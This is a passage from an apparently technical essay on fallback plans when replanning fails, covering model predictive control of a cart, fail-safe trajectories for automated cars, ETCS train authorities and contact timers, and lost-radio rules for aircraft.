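If the new model arrives at step 0, the controller can brake at once and stop at 7, which is safe wherever the wall is. If the model arrives at step 1, the cart can't stop before 9, so it will hit the wall if the new model is right. The plan still has two inputs left, but it is already too late to stop safely. Both inputs are full braking, so carrying on with the plan is now the same as stopping.

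The single coasting step caused the problem, because coasting at speed 2 brings the cart 2 metres closer to the wall without shortening its braking distance. A step of full braking, by contrast, leaves the final stopping point unchanged. An old plan that starts with braking is therefore a much safer fallback than one that delays braking, even if both end in the same place.

A fallback can also turn a solver's failure into a collision. Suppose the new model arrives at step 0, but the solver times out before finding the plan that brakes immediately. If the controller falls back on the approved plan, the cart coasts to 6, and at step 1 no plan is safe under both models, although one was at step 0.

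In *Safe Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, Brüdigam, Jacumet and colleagues (2022) guard against this by testing each input before the machine acts on it. Their main controller is allowed a small probability of breaking a constraint. The algorithm predicts where the controller's next input would take the machine and checks that a more cautious backup controller could take over from there under any disturbance within the assumed bounds. If the check fails, or the main controller finds no plan, the backup controller takes over immediately. It solves a new problem from the current state rather than reusing the old plan.

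A controller of this kind with both wall positions in its model set would not coast at step 0, because from p = 6 and v = 2 it could no longer stop before 8.5. But the check can use only the models available at the time, so if the 8.5-metre model arrives at step 1, the algorithm has already approved the coasting step.

### Adding and removing models

The cart's controller started with one model and gained another. For a controller with several models, the unanimity rule requires a plan to be feasible on all of them, so the plans that pass are those in the overlap:

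plans that pass = F(model 1) ∩ F(model 2) ∩ …

where F(m) is the set of plans that are feasible on model m. Removing a model can only enlarge the overlap. If the old plan was feasible on ten models, it is feasible on any nine of them, and the proof goes through for those nine with the same added input at the end. Adding a model can shrink the overlap, and nothing in the proof keeps the old plan inside it.

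*Set-membership adaptive control* uses this. The designer starts with all plausible values of an unknown quantity, such as braking strengths between 0.8 and 1.2 times nominal, and assumes a bound on the noise. After each step, the controller removes the values that are inconsistent with its measurements. Because the set only shrinks, learning does not invalidate the old plan, provided the planner also keeps margins for the noise.

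Deleting disproved models also matters for the proof. Carts with strong and weak brakes would be in different places after a step of braking. The original approval covered each cart only along its own path, so it did not cover a weakly braked cart starting from where a strongly braked one had ended up. A controller that kept the disproved models in its set might therefore reject a shifted plan that was safe.

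This has two limits. If the controller deletes the true model, perhaps because the noise was larger than the designer assumed, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the real cart. And if the quantity can change over time, as braking force does when brakes wear, the designer has to add some values back between measurements. The old plan then works only if it already allowed for those values.

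Allowing for a model in advance also reduces the cart's progress. If the controller had held both wall positions from the beginning, it could have approved the plan that stops at 7 metres, and that plan would have stayed feasible after the 8.5-metre model was removed. The cart would have stopped 2 metres earlier than under the plan that stops at 9. If the controller receives the 8.5-metre model one step later and the model is right, the cart hits the wall.

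Under Bewley's rule, an extra model can make the old plan harder to replace, but never easier. With a feasibility test, the old plan itself must pass under the new model, so it can lose its approval even if no other plan can replace it.

Soloperto and colleagues deal with changing constraints by computing two plans at once. A *learning trajectory* may pass through areas that the controller only estimates to be safe, while a *backup trajectory* must stay within areas it knows to be safe. Both start with the same input, so the machine can still follow the backup after taking that step. In their simulation, a car with a sensor range of 2.5 metres drives among obstacles it can't see from the start. It adds obstacles to its estimate as it detects them, so a learning trajectory that was possible at one step can become impossible at the next.

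The old learning trajectory is therefore no use for the proof. Soloperto and colleagues instead shift the old backup trajectory and use the result as the starting candidate for both new plans. They assume that whenever the controller updates its known safe area, the area still contains the previous backup trajectory and its terminal region. This assumption holds in the simulation because the safe area only grows. That growth resembles the removal of models, because each newly confirmed patch of road rules out the possibility that something is standing there.

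One of their examples shows that a controller can remain feasible forever without ever reaching its goal. A machine in state 2 has to reach state 0. It can go there directly at a cost of 10, or through state 1 at a cost of 2, but it is not known whether state 1 is safe. Waiting for one step costs 2. The learning trajectory is to wait and then go through state 1, for a total of 4. The backup is to wait and then go directly, for a total of 12. Both start with waiting, so the machine waits. At the next step it faces the same choice and waits again, although a safe route is available. Soloperto and colleagues prevent this with an allowance that shrinks while the machine waits. Eventually no plan that starts with waiting is feasible, and the machine has to go directly.

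The known safe area can't always grow, since people and vehicles move into places that were clear. Benders and colleagues note that the solver may still find a plan every time in such surroundings, but nobody can guarantee this without a further assumption. The designer can assume that each moving obstacle will stay within a known region, which mostly suits places with predictable traffic and otherwise leads to overly cautious plans. The designer can also accept a certain level of risk, or assume that moving obstacles will avoid the robot as long as they can predict its path. If people rely on the robot's predicted path, a sudden stop may itself be dangerous.

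To satisfy assumption 2, Benders and colleagues suggest drawing the permitted region around the previous path so that it contains the whole path. This works while the path is clear. If somebody has pushed a bed onto it, no accurate region will contain the whole path, so the controller has to either abandon the old plan or use an inaccurate region.

### Did the solver run out of time, or did the models disagree?

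A controller may report that it found no plan for different reasons. If its solver ran out of time, the failure is not evidence that conditions have changed, so the five assumptions are as believable as before and the shifted plan is still feasible. Solvers can also fail by returning a bad answer. After a single attempt, one version of Leister and Koeln's controller sometimes settled on a plan that broke the constraints.

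A designer can allow for some of these errors in advance. *Linear model predictive control based on approximate optimal control inputs* (2013) uses solvers that estimate how far their answers might violate the constraints. The controller tightens the constraints to cover that amount, much as the cart's controller allowed for wheel slip.

If the solver shows that no feasible plan exists, at least one of the five assumptions must be false, because together they guarantee a feasible plan. The shifted plan depends on the same assumptions, so the case for carrying on is weaker when the models conflict than when the failure is only computational. A controller that handles both failures the same way will sometimes follow the old plan just after the solver has shown that it is unsafe.

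The controller can often tell the difference by running the shifted plan through every model in the current set, starting from the state it has just measured. This takes n predictions per model and no search. If the plan passes, it has been approved again and replanning isn't really blocked. If it fails, the controller can compare the measured state with the one it predicted a step earlier. A large difference suggests that the model of the machine is wrong or that a disturbance was larger than expected. At step 1 the cart is at 6 with speed 2, exactly as predicted, so the plan must have failed because of the wall. The check can't detect dangers that every model in the set leaves out.

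Benders and colleagues advise against running the old prediction when the problem becomes infeasible. They warn that this can be dangerous because an open-loop plan doesn't account for changes in the robot's state or surroundings. They recommend stopping instead, then using the log to find the cause of the infeasibility and fixing it. They use the shifted plan in the proof and as a starting point for the solver.

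Leister and Koeln's fallback seems to go against this advice, but the two cases differ. Their controller keeps measuring and correcting while it follows the old plan, so it responds to changes in the machine's state, though not to a constraint that has moved. It is also meant for systems that may have no safe way to stop. On some aircraft missions, no steady state satisfies all the limits at once, so the fuel system can't do the equivalent of a robot standing still. A ground robot can usually stop safely if it has enough room. For the cart, the advice to stop helps at step 0 but makes no difference at step 1.

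## Automated vehicles: plans that end at a standstill

The cart in the previous section got into trouble because its approved plan let it coast past the last point from which it could stop short of the nearer wall. Designers of automated vehicles try to prevent this by having the planner accept a plan only if it includes a safe ending, usually a stop, that avoids a collision whatever other road users might lawfully do. If replanning later fails, the vehicle follows the stored plan to its safe ending.

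Ending the stored plan at a standstill narrows the difference between carrying on and stopping but doesn't remove it. A vehicle following the plan may hold its speed for a while before it brakes, and the plan can still go out of date in the meantime.

### Fail-safe trajectories

A *trajectory* is a path with a time attached to each point. A *fail-safe* trajectory avoids collisions however the surrounding vehicles move, as long as they obey traffic rules. Magdici and Althoff built theirs in two parts in 2016, as Brüdigam, Olbrich and colleagues explain in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020). The planner first computes an efficient trajectory from the most likely movements of the other vehicles. It then works out everywhere those vehicles could reach and finds the last point on the efficient trajectory that is certain to be collision-free.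 From that point it adds an emergency trajectory that brings the car to a standstill.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, turn this kind of check into a safety layer for existing planners. The planner proposes a trajectory, and the layer verifies it and supplies a fallback in critical situations. The standard is *legal safety*, meaning that the vehicle never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules. Each lawful combination of movements by the other vehicles is therefore a model in the set, and a trajectory passes only if it is safe under all of them. Pek and colleagues demonstrated the layer in critical urban situations. Verification has to happen during the drive because there are too many traffic situations to verify in advance, even after grouping similar ones, as Pek, Koschi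 and Althoff point out in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*.

Pek has also noted that earlier verification methods were too slow for planners that replan 20 or more times a second and couldn't rule out collisions over an unlimited time, and that many had no alternative plan when a situation was unsafe. A stored trajectory that ends at a standstill provides the alternative plan. It also extends the guarantee beyond the planner's horizon, since a stationary car needs no further instructions.

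### One planning cycle

Brüdigam and colleagues combine two planners, much like the main and backup controllers in the previous section. The optimistic planner accepts a small risk, which lets it overtake and change lanes. The fail-safe planner must avoid every position that another vehicle could reach. In their simulations, the car replans every 0.2 seconds, and both planners look two seconds ahead. A cycle normally goes like this:

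1. **Plan.** The optimistic planner computes a trajectory, such as the start of an overtaking manoeuvre. The car doesn't act on it yet.
2. **Predict.** For each surrounding vehicle, the algorithm computes the area it could occupy at each step by braking, accelerating or moving sideways up to assumed limits. Traffic rules make these areas smaller. For example, the other vehicles don't reverse, don't hit the vehicle in front of them and change lanes at most once within the two seconds.
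3. **Verify.** The algorithm works out where the first input of the optimistic plan would take the car. From that state, the fail-safe planner looks for a trajectory that avoids all the predicted areas. At its end, the car must be in one lane, pointing straight along the road, with enough distance to the vehicle in front for both to brake fully without colliding.
4. **Store.** If the fail-safe planner finds such a trajectory, the car applies the optimistic input. The algorithm stores the fail-safe trajectory and adds full braking to its end.
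5. **Follow the old plan on failure.** If the fail-safe planner finds nothing, the car applies the next input of the trajectory it stored earlier, and tries again 0.2 seconds later.

If the optimistic planner finds no trajectory, the fail-safe planner starts from the car's current state instead, and the car applies the first input of the resulting plan.

The simulated car travels at about 27 metres per second and can brake at 9 metres per second squared, so braking at once stops it in 3 seconds and 40.5 metres. If it first follows a stored trajectory that holds that speed through its two-second fail-safe part, it takes 5 seconds and about 95 metres to stop.

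The failure in step 5 is often weak evidence about the old plan. The fail-safe planner searched from the state that the optimistic input would have produced, so its failure suggests only that this input would lead to a state with no safe trajectory. If the planner also fails from the car's present state, one of the assumptions behind the stored trajectory may be false, or the solver may have run out of time or used simplified constraints that excluded a safe trajectory. The algorithm treats all these failures alike and follows the stored trajectory without checking it again.

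### Why the stored trajectory stays safe

The stored trajectory avoids every position the other vehicles could reach, and the range of those positions narrows as time passes. Suppose the vehicle ahead is moving at 20 metres per second and, as in the simulations, can brake at up to 9 metres per second squared or accelerate at up to 5. In two seconds it can travel between 22 and 50 metres. If it holds its speed for the first second, it will have covered between 35.5 and 42.5 metres after two. Observing the vehicle has removed models from the set, and as with the cart, removing models can't invalidate the plan.

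The theorem of Brüdigam and colleagues extends this to any number of steps by induction, as in the proof of recursive feasibility. A safe trajectory exists at every step if the car starts with one, its model of itself is exact, and its model of the other vehicles includes everything they can do. The guarantee also requires those vehicles to obey the assumed rules and the car to be able to brake at least as hard as they can.

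### How the combined planner performed

The main simulations put the automated car on a three-lane motorway with five other vehicles. The table gives the cost of each run. In ordinary traffic, most of the difference in cost comes from how well the car kept to its preferred speed.

| Planner | Ordinary traffic | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic only | 11.3 | collision |
| Fail-safe only | 40,300 | 42,800 |
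| Both combined | 11.3 | 33,400 |

In ordinary traffic, the combined planner overtook two slower vehicles without needing its fallback, while the fail-safe planner alone never overtook. In the emergency, one vehicle braked to a halt in the left lane. A second vehicle avoided it by moving into the centre lane, just as the automated car was moving there from the right. The car hit the second vehicle when it used only the optimistic planner. With both planners, it followed newly computed fail-safe plans from step 27 and returned to the right lane. At step 37 the optimistic planner proposed overtaking again, but the fail-safe planner could not find a safe way out of that manoeuvre, so the car used the trajectory it had stored at step 36.

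The planner relied more on new fail-safe plans here than on the old plan. Brüdigam and colleagues also chose the scenario so that the optimistic planner would crash. They say it usually doesn't, even when other vehicles do something highly unlikely. In a further 1,000 runs of 25 seconds each, with random starting positions and speeds, the combined planner had no collisions. But the other vehicles kept to their lanes and speeds throughout, so these runs didn't test how the planner responds to unexpected behavior.

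The calculations were also too slow for real traffic. In the ordinary scenario, the optimistic planner took 0.11 seconds on average and the fail-safe planner 0.15. The fail-safe planner needs the optimistic planner's result, so together they took 0.26 seconds, longer than the 0.2-second cycle. In the emergency, they took 0.37 seconds. Brüdigam and colleagues would treat a late result as a failure and use the stored trajectory. A real car using that desktop computer would therefore have relied on its old plans much more often than the simulated one did. Faster software could probably fix this.

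### When the car can no longer trust its cameras

The verification step assumes that the vehicle has measured its surroundings to within a known error. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, plan for cases where this assumption fails. Their examples are a drone and a taxiing aircraft that each use a neural network to estimate their position from camera images. The network's estimates can be wrong by any amount in conditions unlike those in its training data, such as heavy rain.

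Their controller therefore prepares a fallback that doesn't need the network. The designer first identifies a *recovery set*, states in which the vehicle can stay safe using only the measurements that still work. For the aircraft, this means standing still. At every step, the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that start with the same input. The fallback plan must reach the recovery set within the horizon despite any disturbance or estimation error within assumed bounds. A monitor scores how unusual the camera images look. If it raises an alarm, the controller stops replanning and follows the fallback plan from the previous step.

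This is an unusually good reason to carry on with an old plan. Most plans become less reliable than a new one would be because the agent has learned something since making them. Here the newest information is the least reliable, and the old plan uses the last estimates the vehicle could trust.

The main theorem applies when a suitable pair of plans exists at the start, the disturbances are bounded, the measurements used by the fallback are always accurate, and the network's errors stay within their bound until the alarm. Under these conditions, the controller can find a new pair of plans at every step before the alarm, and the vehicle keeps to its constraints before and after it.

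The theorem doesn't cover an alarm that comes too late. For this, Sinha and colleagues calibrate the monitor on trial runs in which they know the vehicle's true position. They prove that

probability of a safe run ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − d

where δ is the risk the designer accepts when setting the monitor, n is the number of trial runs in which the network failed, and d measures how much the failures in use differ from those in the trials. If δ is 10%, the network failed in 49 trials and conditions haven't changed, the vehicle stays safe with a probability of at least 88%. Nobody can calculate d in advance without further assumptions, so the guarantee is weakest when the vehicle meets a new kind of failure.

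Sinha and colleagues tested the aircraft in a realistic flight simulator. They had trained the network on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and the test conditions included rain, snow and darkness. They did 100 calibration runs, then 900 test runs. With a total risk tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. Over 80% of the runs in which it braked to a stop would have ended in failure if it had continued. After an alarm, the aircraft can't return to normal operation, because the statistical guarantee doesn't cover restarting.

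### Checking the stored trajectory against the car's position

*Safety-oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (Emam and Gerdts, 2025) describes three fallbacks for a car whose planner misses a deadline. One is an unfinished version of the new plan. The planner starts with the edges of the road as its only boundaries, then moves them inwards around the obstacles in up to 20 rounds, improving the plan each time. If time runs out, the car can use the latest version, provided it passes a safety check.

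The car can also reuse the rest of the previous trajectory if it passes two checks. The function isSafe tests whether the trajectory keeps to the constraints, within a small tolerance, and never goes backwards along the road. The function isValid compares the car's present state with the state the old trajectory predicted. If the difference is small, the controller corrects the old inputs using *sensitivities*, which estimate how the best inputs change with the car's state. For example, if the old trajectory predicted that the car would now be 12 metres along the road and it is at 11.9 metres, a correction may be enough. If the wheels have slipped and the car is at 10 metres, the controller probably needs a new plan. Emam and Gerdts don't give a general threshold for how small the difference must be.

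isValid detects only that the car is no longer where the plan expected it to be. If a pallet falls onto the road, the car's position still matches the plan, so isValid passes. Only isSafe can then reject the trajectory, and only if the sensors have detected the pallet.

The remaining fallback is a separate calculation that plans a stop within the permitted driving area. It can run on its own controller alongside the main planner. It leaves out the main planner's extra safety margins, so the car may still be able to plan a stop when it can't plan to keep driving normally.

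Emam and Gerdts simulated each method in two scenarios. In one, the car overtook a slow-moving obstacle with every method. In the other, it had to steer sharply around two obstacles, one on each side of the reference path. The version that reused the previous trajectory got through both turns but failed at a narrow point afterwards. The version with the stopping calculation got through by braking repeatedly, and the version that tightened the boundaries gradually was smoother and slowed down very little.

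Slowing down made the planning problem easier, so the main planner could find a new trajectory and continue. The cart example did not show this advantage of braking. Following the old trajectory did not make the problem easier at the narrow point. But two scenarios are little evidence, and the design has no proof comparable to that of Brüdigam and colleagues. It predicts one movement for each obstacle instead of all lawful ones, and its stopping calculation penalises speed without strictly requiring a standstill.

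### How a stored trajectory becomes invalid

Althoff and Dolan tested verification on a real car at Carnegie Mellon University in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014). They state that the guarantee covers only the uncertainties and behaviours in the model. A stored trajectory can therefore become invalid even if the verification contained no error.

Another road user may do something outside the predicted set. In the simulations by Brüdigam and colleagues, the other vehicles can accelerate sideways at no more than 0.4 metres per second squared. A vehicle with no initial sideways speed can therefore move at most 0.8 metres across the road in two seconds, plus a small allowance for sensor noise. The gap between two cars centred in neighbouring lanes is 1.5 metres, so the prediction doesn't include a sudden swerve into the next lane. A designer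 can widen the limits, but then fewer trajectories pass. Brüdigam and colleagues argue that no prediction can reliably account for drivers who break the traffic rules.

The car may also have missed an object. Suppose a car travelling at 27 metres per second stores a trajectory that holds its speed for two seconds, and just afterwards its sensors detect a pallet 70 metres ahead. Full braking would stop the car in 40.5 metres. If replanning kept failing and the car followed the stored trajectory, it would start braking only after 54 metres and hit the pallet at 21 metres per second. Checking the stored trajectory against the new list of objects would reveal the collision immediately, and the car could brake instead.

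Finally, the car may not follow the trajectory accurately. If worn brakes slow the car at only 6 metres per second squared instead of 9, it needs about 61 metres to stop from 27 metres per second, 20 more than planned. The stored trajectory of Brüdigam and colleagues is a list of inputs with no corrections, and full braking leaves no spare braking force for correction. Comparing the car's state with the predicted state, as isValid does, could detect the problem once braking had begun, but by then the car might have no better option. Planning with gentler braking than the car can achieve would leave room for correction.

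### Stopping in a dangerous place

Brüdigam and colleagues define a car standing still in a lane as safe, with no exception for motorways, tunnels or level crossings. They assume in their prediction that vehicles coming from behind will avoid the car. This makes a rear-end collision the other driver's fault but doesn't prevent it. By the same definition, the delivery robot that stalled on railway tracks in Miami would have counted as safe.

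Once the car has stopped, it has completed the moving part of its stored trajectory. The algorithm keeps searching for a new plan, and the car drives off when one is found. But a plan for moving must be safe against every predicted movement of the other vehicles, while standing still needs no further approval. If traffic keeps passing, the car may stay where it is even though waiting has become the greater risk, because the algorithm cannot compare the danger of standing still with the danger of moving. Planners can also get stuck without such an emergency. Dahlin and Karayiannidis (2023), in *Autonomous Navigation with Convergence Guarantees in Complex Dynamic Environments*, note that some path-following controllers come to a complete stop where obstacles overlap.

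Sinha and colleagues prevent the problem by leaving dangerous places out of the recovery set. In one simulation, a drone has to cross a road, and its fallback is to land if it loses its vision. The recovery set includes the ground on both sides but not the road. The drone first keeps a near-side landing available, then slows down, and crosses only once it has a fallback plan for landing on the far side. They also simulated a drone that looked for a landing place only after its vision had failed, and it came down on the road.

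A car could use the same rule at a level crossing. Suppose the tracks lie 40 to 50 metres ahead, and the car is 5 metres long, moves at 10 metres per second and can stop in 10 metres. The car can still stop before the tracks until its front has travelled 30 metres. Beyond that point, its stored trajectory must take it all the way across, so that its front stops at least 55 metres from the start. The car therefore has to check that there is room on the far side before it passes the 30-metre mark, and otherwise wait in front of the tracks. If replanning fails when its front is at 35 metres, braking at once would leave the car on the tracks, while following the stored trajectory would take it clear of them in about three seconds.

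## Trains under the European control system: permission that runs out

An automated car's stored trajectory lasts only a few seconds, so it has little time to go out of date. A train may have permission to travel several kilometres, and it can lose contact with the people who might need to withdraw that permission. The European Train Control System (ETCS), the common system for supervising trains across Europe, handles this with time limits. If a limit passes without renewal, the permission shrinks or the train brakes without anyone having to make a new decision.

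### What a movement authority permits

A *movement authority* is permission for one train to travel as far as a stated point, the *end of authority*. On lines with ETCS Level 2, which relies on continuous radio contact, a trackside computer called the *radio block centre* issues these authorities. It works with the *interlocking*, the system that sets and locks routes. ERTMS Users Group's *Overall ETCS* (2024), a guideline for engineers, recommends that before the centre issues an authority with full supervision, it should check that the track is unoccupied and that no other train still in the section holds an authority for it.

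The authority is the train's last approved plan, although it is looser than a car's trajectory. It sets how far the train may go and comes with speed limits, but the driver can choose any speed below them. The on-board computer uses these limits and the train's braking ability to work out where braking must begin. The European Union Agency for Railways, ERA (2022), divides this function into advising the driver and providing a "parachute", which brakes the train if the driver doesn't. The calculation relies on the deceleration that the emergency brake is guaranteed to achieve.

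Suppose a train runs at 180 km/h, or 50 metres per second, and brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared, an invented but plausible figure. It needs 2.5 kilometres to stop. If its authority ends 8 kilometres ahead, it can hold its speed for 5.5 kilometres before it has to brake. Like the car's stored trajectory, the authority ends at a standstill even if no further message arrives, but conditions on those 8 kilometres of track can change a lot in the meantime.

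### Timers that shorten the authority

The trackside equipment can attach a timer to a section of the authority. According to ERA's glossary entry *Section timer*, the section stops being available when the timer reaches its set value, and the authority shrinks. The equipment can also set a location where the timer stops, so a train that gets there in time keeps the section.

Suppose the last section of a train's authority begins 4 kilometres ahead, and the train has 120 seconds to reach it before a timer expires. At 50 metres per second, the train arrives after 80 seconds, and the section stays in its authority. At 25 metres per second, it is still 1,000 metres short when the timer expires, but it needs only 625 metres to brake, so it can stop before the section. At 32 metres per second, it is 160 metres short and needs 1,024 metres to brake, so it will run 864 metres into a section that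 its authority no longer includes.

The interlocking therefore can't give the section to another train as soon as the timer expires. The ERTMS Users Group recommends that interlocking logic allow for both the timeout and the possible delay in the train's reaction. While the radio works, the centre can use a faster method and propose a shorter authority, which the train accepts only if it can still stop in time. Acceptance confirms that the train won't use the rest of the route, so the interlocking can release that part without waiting for a timer.

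Other timers govern the *overlap*, a stretch of track beyond the end of authority that the interlocking keeps clear in case the train overruns. In some countries the interlocking releases the overlap when its timer expires, and in others when it detects that the train has stopped. ETCS has its own overlap timer. When it expires, the on-board computer stops using the overlap and adjusts the speed at which the train may approach the end of its authority. The guideline recommends that the interlocking's timer not expire before the ETCS one, because the interlocking could then release track that the on-board computer still uses as a safety margin.

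### A limit on silence

A section timer limits the use of a particular stretch of track. Another limit, T_NVCONTACT, applies wherever the train is. ERA's *T_NVCONTACT* defines it as the longest time without a safe message from the radio block centre before the train reacts. When the limit passes, there are three permitted reactions, as ERA's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, a chapter of its handbook for drivers, explains:

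| Reaction | Effect on the train |
|---|---|
| Train trip | The emergency brake stops the train, and the driver must follow a special procedure before restarting |
| Service brake | The normal brakes slow the train until a new consistent message arrives or it stops |
| None | The train continues under its remaining authority |

The "NV" stands for "national value", a setting that each country's infrastructure manager chooses. The *National Values Standard* from RSSB, the British rail safety body, describes these settings as a way to meet an area's performance and safety requirements. In Germany, DB Netz's *Übersicht der nationalen Werte für ETCS* (2022) gives a limit of 40 seconds for Level 2 lines, after which the train applies its service brakes. According to ERA's *SUBSET-054* (2023), national values stay valid until the train receives new ones, often at a national border.

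The reaction does not apply in a *radio hole*, a stretch where the designers know the train will have no contact, because silence there is no reason to think anything has gone wrong.

### One train from the last message to standstill

With the German settings, the train travelling at 50 metres per second would lose contact as follows. Its authority extends 8 kilometres from its position at the start, and the figures leave out the time the brakes take to build up force.

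| Time | Distance travelled | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | The radio block centre creates its last message |
| 2 s | 100 m | The train receives the message |
| 40 s | 2,000 m | The contact limit passes and the service brake comes on |
| 140 s | 4,500 m | The train stops, and its authority shrinks to its current position |

The German limit runs from when the centre creates a message, not from when the train receives it, so a delayed message doesn't count as new. A message that took 35 seconds to arrive would keep the train running for only five more seconds.

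If contact returns at 70 seconds, when the train has slowed to 35 metres per second, the brake releases and the train can continue under the authority it already has. If the train stops before it receives a new authority, it loses the remaining 3.5 kilometres of the old one.

The contact limit may make no difference to a train with a shorter authority. If the authority had ended 3 kilometres ahead, the train would have had to start braking after 500 metres, only ten seconds after the centre created the last message. In this example, the limit stops the train early only if the authority extends more than 4.5 kilometres.

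### What has to happen before the train moves again

A symbol in the cab shows the driver that the radio connection is lost, and the text "Communication error" appears when the brake comes on. Under ERA's rules, the driver checks the ETCS level and the identifiers of the radio network and the radio block centre, and corrects them if necessary. If the connection still fails, the driver tells the signaller. The train can continue normally if the centre sends a new authority. Otherwise, it may not move until the signaller authorises the driver to pass the end of authority, which is now directly in front of the train.

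The driver then uses *override*, which temporarily prevents ETCS from tripping the train for passing that point. On German Level 2 lines, override normally lasts at most 400 metres or 255 seconds, and the train may not exceed 40 km/h. It ends sooner if, for example, the train passes the old end of authority or receives a new authority to proceed, according to ERA's *Authorising the passing of an EOA (OVR)*.

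After a trip, the driver follows the trip procedure, and the signaller decides whether the train can move and under what restrictions. The signaller must also revoke any emergency stop order before authorising the driver to restart.

This permission is more recent, but it may rest on weaker checks than the old one. The ERTMS Users Group says that when the interlocking or ETCS has failed, the signaller is fully responsible for letting trains into a section. If the signaller uses an auxiliary signal, the interlocking doesn't check everything it would for a normal route, such as whether the track is free and the points are locked. The guideline warns that accidents could happen if the signaller ignores an operating rule. The low speed limit reduces some of this risk, because at 40 km/h the example train needs only about 120 metres to stop instead of 2,500.

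### How long should the limit be?

The limit protects against dangers that arise after the centre has issued the authority. In a scenario from Europe's Rail's *Emergency shortening of MA for a specific location by Signaller action* (2026), a signaller learns of a danger on the line, perhaps by phone, and checks whether any train is heading towards it. The signaller can then shorten that train's authority. Landslide detectors and tunnel alarms can also lead the centre to order a stop. None of these orders can reach a train that has lost its radio connection, so the contact limit restricts how far such a train can go:

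distance from the last message to standstill = v × T + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, T the contact limit and a the deceleration. A shorter limit reduces this distance but makes the train brake for more harmless interruptions. To see the trade-off, suppose that gaps between messages last eight seconds on average and follow an exponential distribution, so that longer gaps are steadily rarer. For the train at 50 metres per second, the results are:

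| Contact limit | Distance from last message to standstill | Braking per 1,000 gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 3,000 m | 287 |
| 20 s | 3,500 m | 82 |
| 40 s | 4,500 m | 7 |
| 60 s | 5,500 m | 0.6 |

Raising the limit from 10 to 20 seconds prevents about 200 brake applications and adds 500 metres, while raising it from 40 to 60 prevents only about six and adds a kilometre. Real gaps are less regular, because a faulty modem can stay silent for hours and a stretch of poor coverage affects every train that passes. But the best limit clearly depends on the radio network, and the ERTMS Users Group advises railways to match the limit to the network to avoid undesirable braking. It also notes that if the limit is shorter than the delay before the cab shows a lost connection, the train may brake before the driver sees any warning.

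The reaction also affects how much a gap slows the train. After a gap of 45 seconds, a train with the German settings has braked for five seconds and slowed from 180 to 171 km/h. If the reaction were a trip, the same gap would bring the train to a stop. A railway that uses the service brake can therefore accept a shorter limit than one that trips its trains.

Bewley's rule has no such limit, so one optimistic model can keep an agent on its old plan indefinitely. Under the contact limit, a train that loses contact carries on only for a fixed time and then stops, whatever anyone believes about the track ahead. This makes the worst case easy to calculate, but the train will brake even when the line is clear.

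### When messages arrive but the important one doesn't

Every message resets the contact timer, including those unrelated to safety. Suppose the centre sends a shortened authority, but poor reception prevents it from arriving. If a routine message gets through 30 seconds later, the timer restarts and the train continues under the old authority, which is no longer valid. The ERTMS Users Group therefore recommends that the centre send no routine messages while it is waiting for the train to acknowledge an emergency message or a shortened authority.

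A lost message from the train to the centre can leave the train waiting unnecessarily. The on-board computer can request a new authority, but a setting stored from an earlier line may prevent it from repeating the request. If the first request is lost and the centre sends authorities only on request, neither side acts. Under the guideline, the centre prevents this by sending new request settings as soon as it establishes contact.

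Even an order that arrives may have no effect. A *conditional emergency stop* is an order to stop at a given location, but a train that has already passed that location rejects the order and keeps its old authority. If the danger is further along, the centre has to send an unconditional stop.

Engineers are still adding to the list of known hazards in ETCS. UNISIG, a consortium of companies that supply the system, has kept a record of these hazards since at least 2007, and its *ETCS Hazard Log* (2022) shows six additions in April 2022.

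### Why stopping is usually safer, and where it isn't

A stopped train is better protected than a car stopped in a motorway lane, which relies on other drivers to avoid it. The train occupies a section of track, and the radio block centre should not give another train a full-supervision authority for that section. Stopping also keeps the train from reaching any danger further along the line. An aircraft that loses radio contact cannot stop and wait safely in the air, which is one reason the rules generally have pilots continue.

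But some places are bad for stopping. ERTMS Users Group's *Comparison X2R5 ENG rules and HTD guideline* (2023) advises designers to avoid authorities that end in tunnels, over level crossings or at junctions. It also warns about powerless sections, where a stopped electric train may be unable to draw current to restart.

Designers can keep planned stopping points away from these places, but the contact limit can stop a train anywhere. In the earlier example, if a tunnel ran from 3 to 6 kilometres beyond the train's position at the last message, the train would stop 1.5 kilometres inside it. Marking the tunnel as a non-stopping area wouldn't prevent this, since ETCS uses such areas only to inform the driver.

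If the designers know that the tunnel has no radio coverage, they can declare it a radio hole, so that losing contact there doesn't make the train brake. At 50 metres per second, the front of the train would pass through in a minute. But during that minute, no order to stop could reach the train by radio, even if there were a fire at the far end.

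## Aircraft without radio contact: the last clearance and the 2006 collision over Brazil

An aircraft can't stop and wait as a train can, so aviation authorities have rules for pilots whose radio fails. In cloud, pilots should mostly continue the flight. Depending on the rule, they follow either the last *clearance*, which is air traffic control's permission to fly a given route at a given altitude, or the *filed flight plan*, which is what the operator requested before departure. The two can differ, and a difference of this kind contributed to a 2006 collision over Brazil that killed 154 people.

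### The US rule

The US rule is section 91.185 of the federal aviation regulations, and its text is in eCFR's *IFR operations*. Pilots who can fly by sight continue that way and land as soon as practicable. Pilots who have to rely on instruments take the first of these routes that applies:

1. The route in the last clearance.
2. If a controller was steering the aircraft by radar, the direct line from the point of failure to the place the controller was steering it towards.
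3. If they have no assigned route, the one that the controller told them to expect.
4. If they have neither, the route in the filed flight plan.

On each segment of the route, the pilots fly at the highest of three altitudes: the one in the last clearance, the minimum for instrument flight on that segment, and any that the controller told them to expect later. Suppose a controller has cleared a flight to 7,000 feet and told the pilots to expect 9,000 after ten minutes, and then the radio fails. They stay at 7,000 feet until the ten minutes are up, then climb to 9,000. If the next segment crosses mountains and has a minimum of 11,000 feet, they climb to 11,000 for that segment and return to 9,000 after it. Flying at the highest of the three altitudes keeps the aircraft clear of the ground, though not necessarily of other aircraft.

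Under the same rule, the pilots begin their descent as close as possible to the time at which the controller told them to expect further clearance or, if they have no such time, to their estimated time of arrival. The rule does not use the altitudes in the filed plan.

### The international rule

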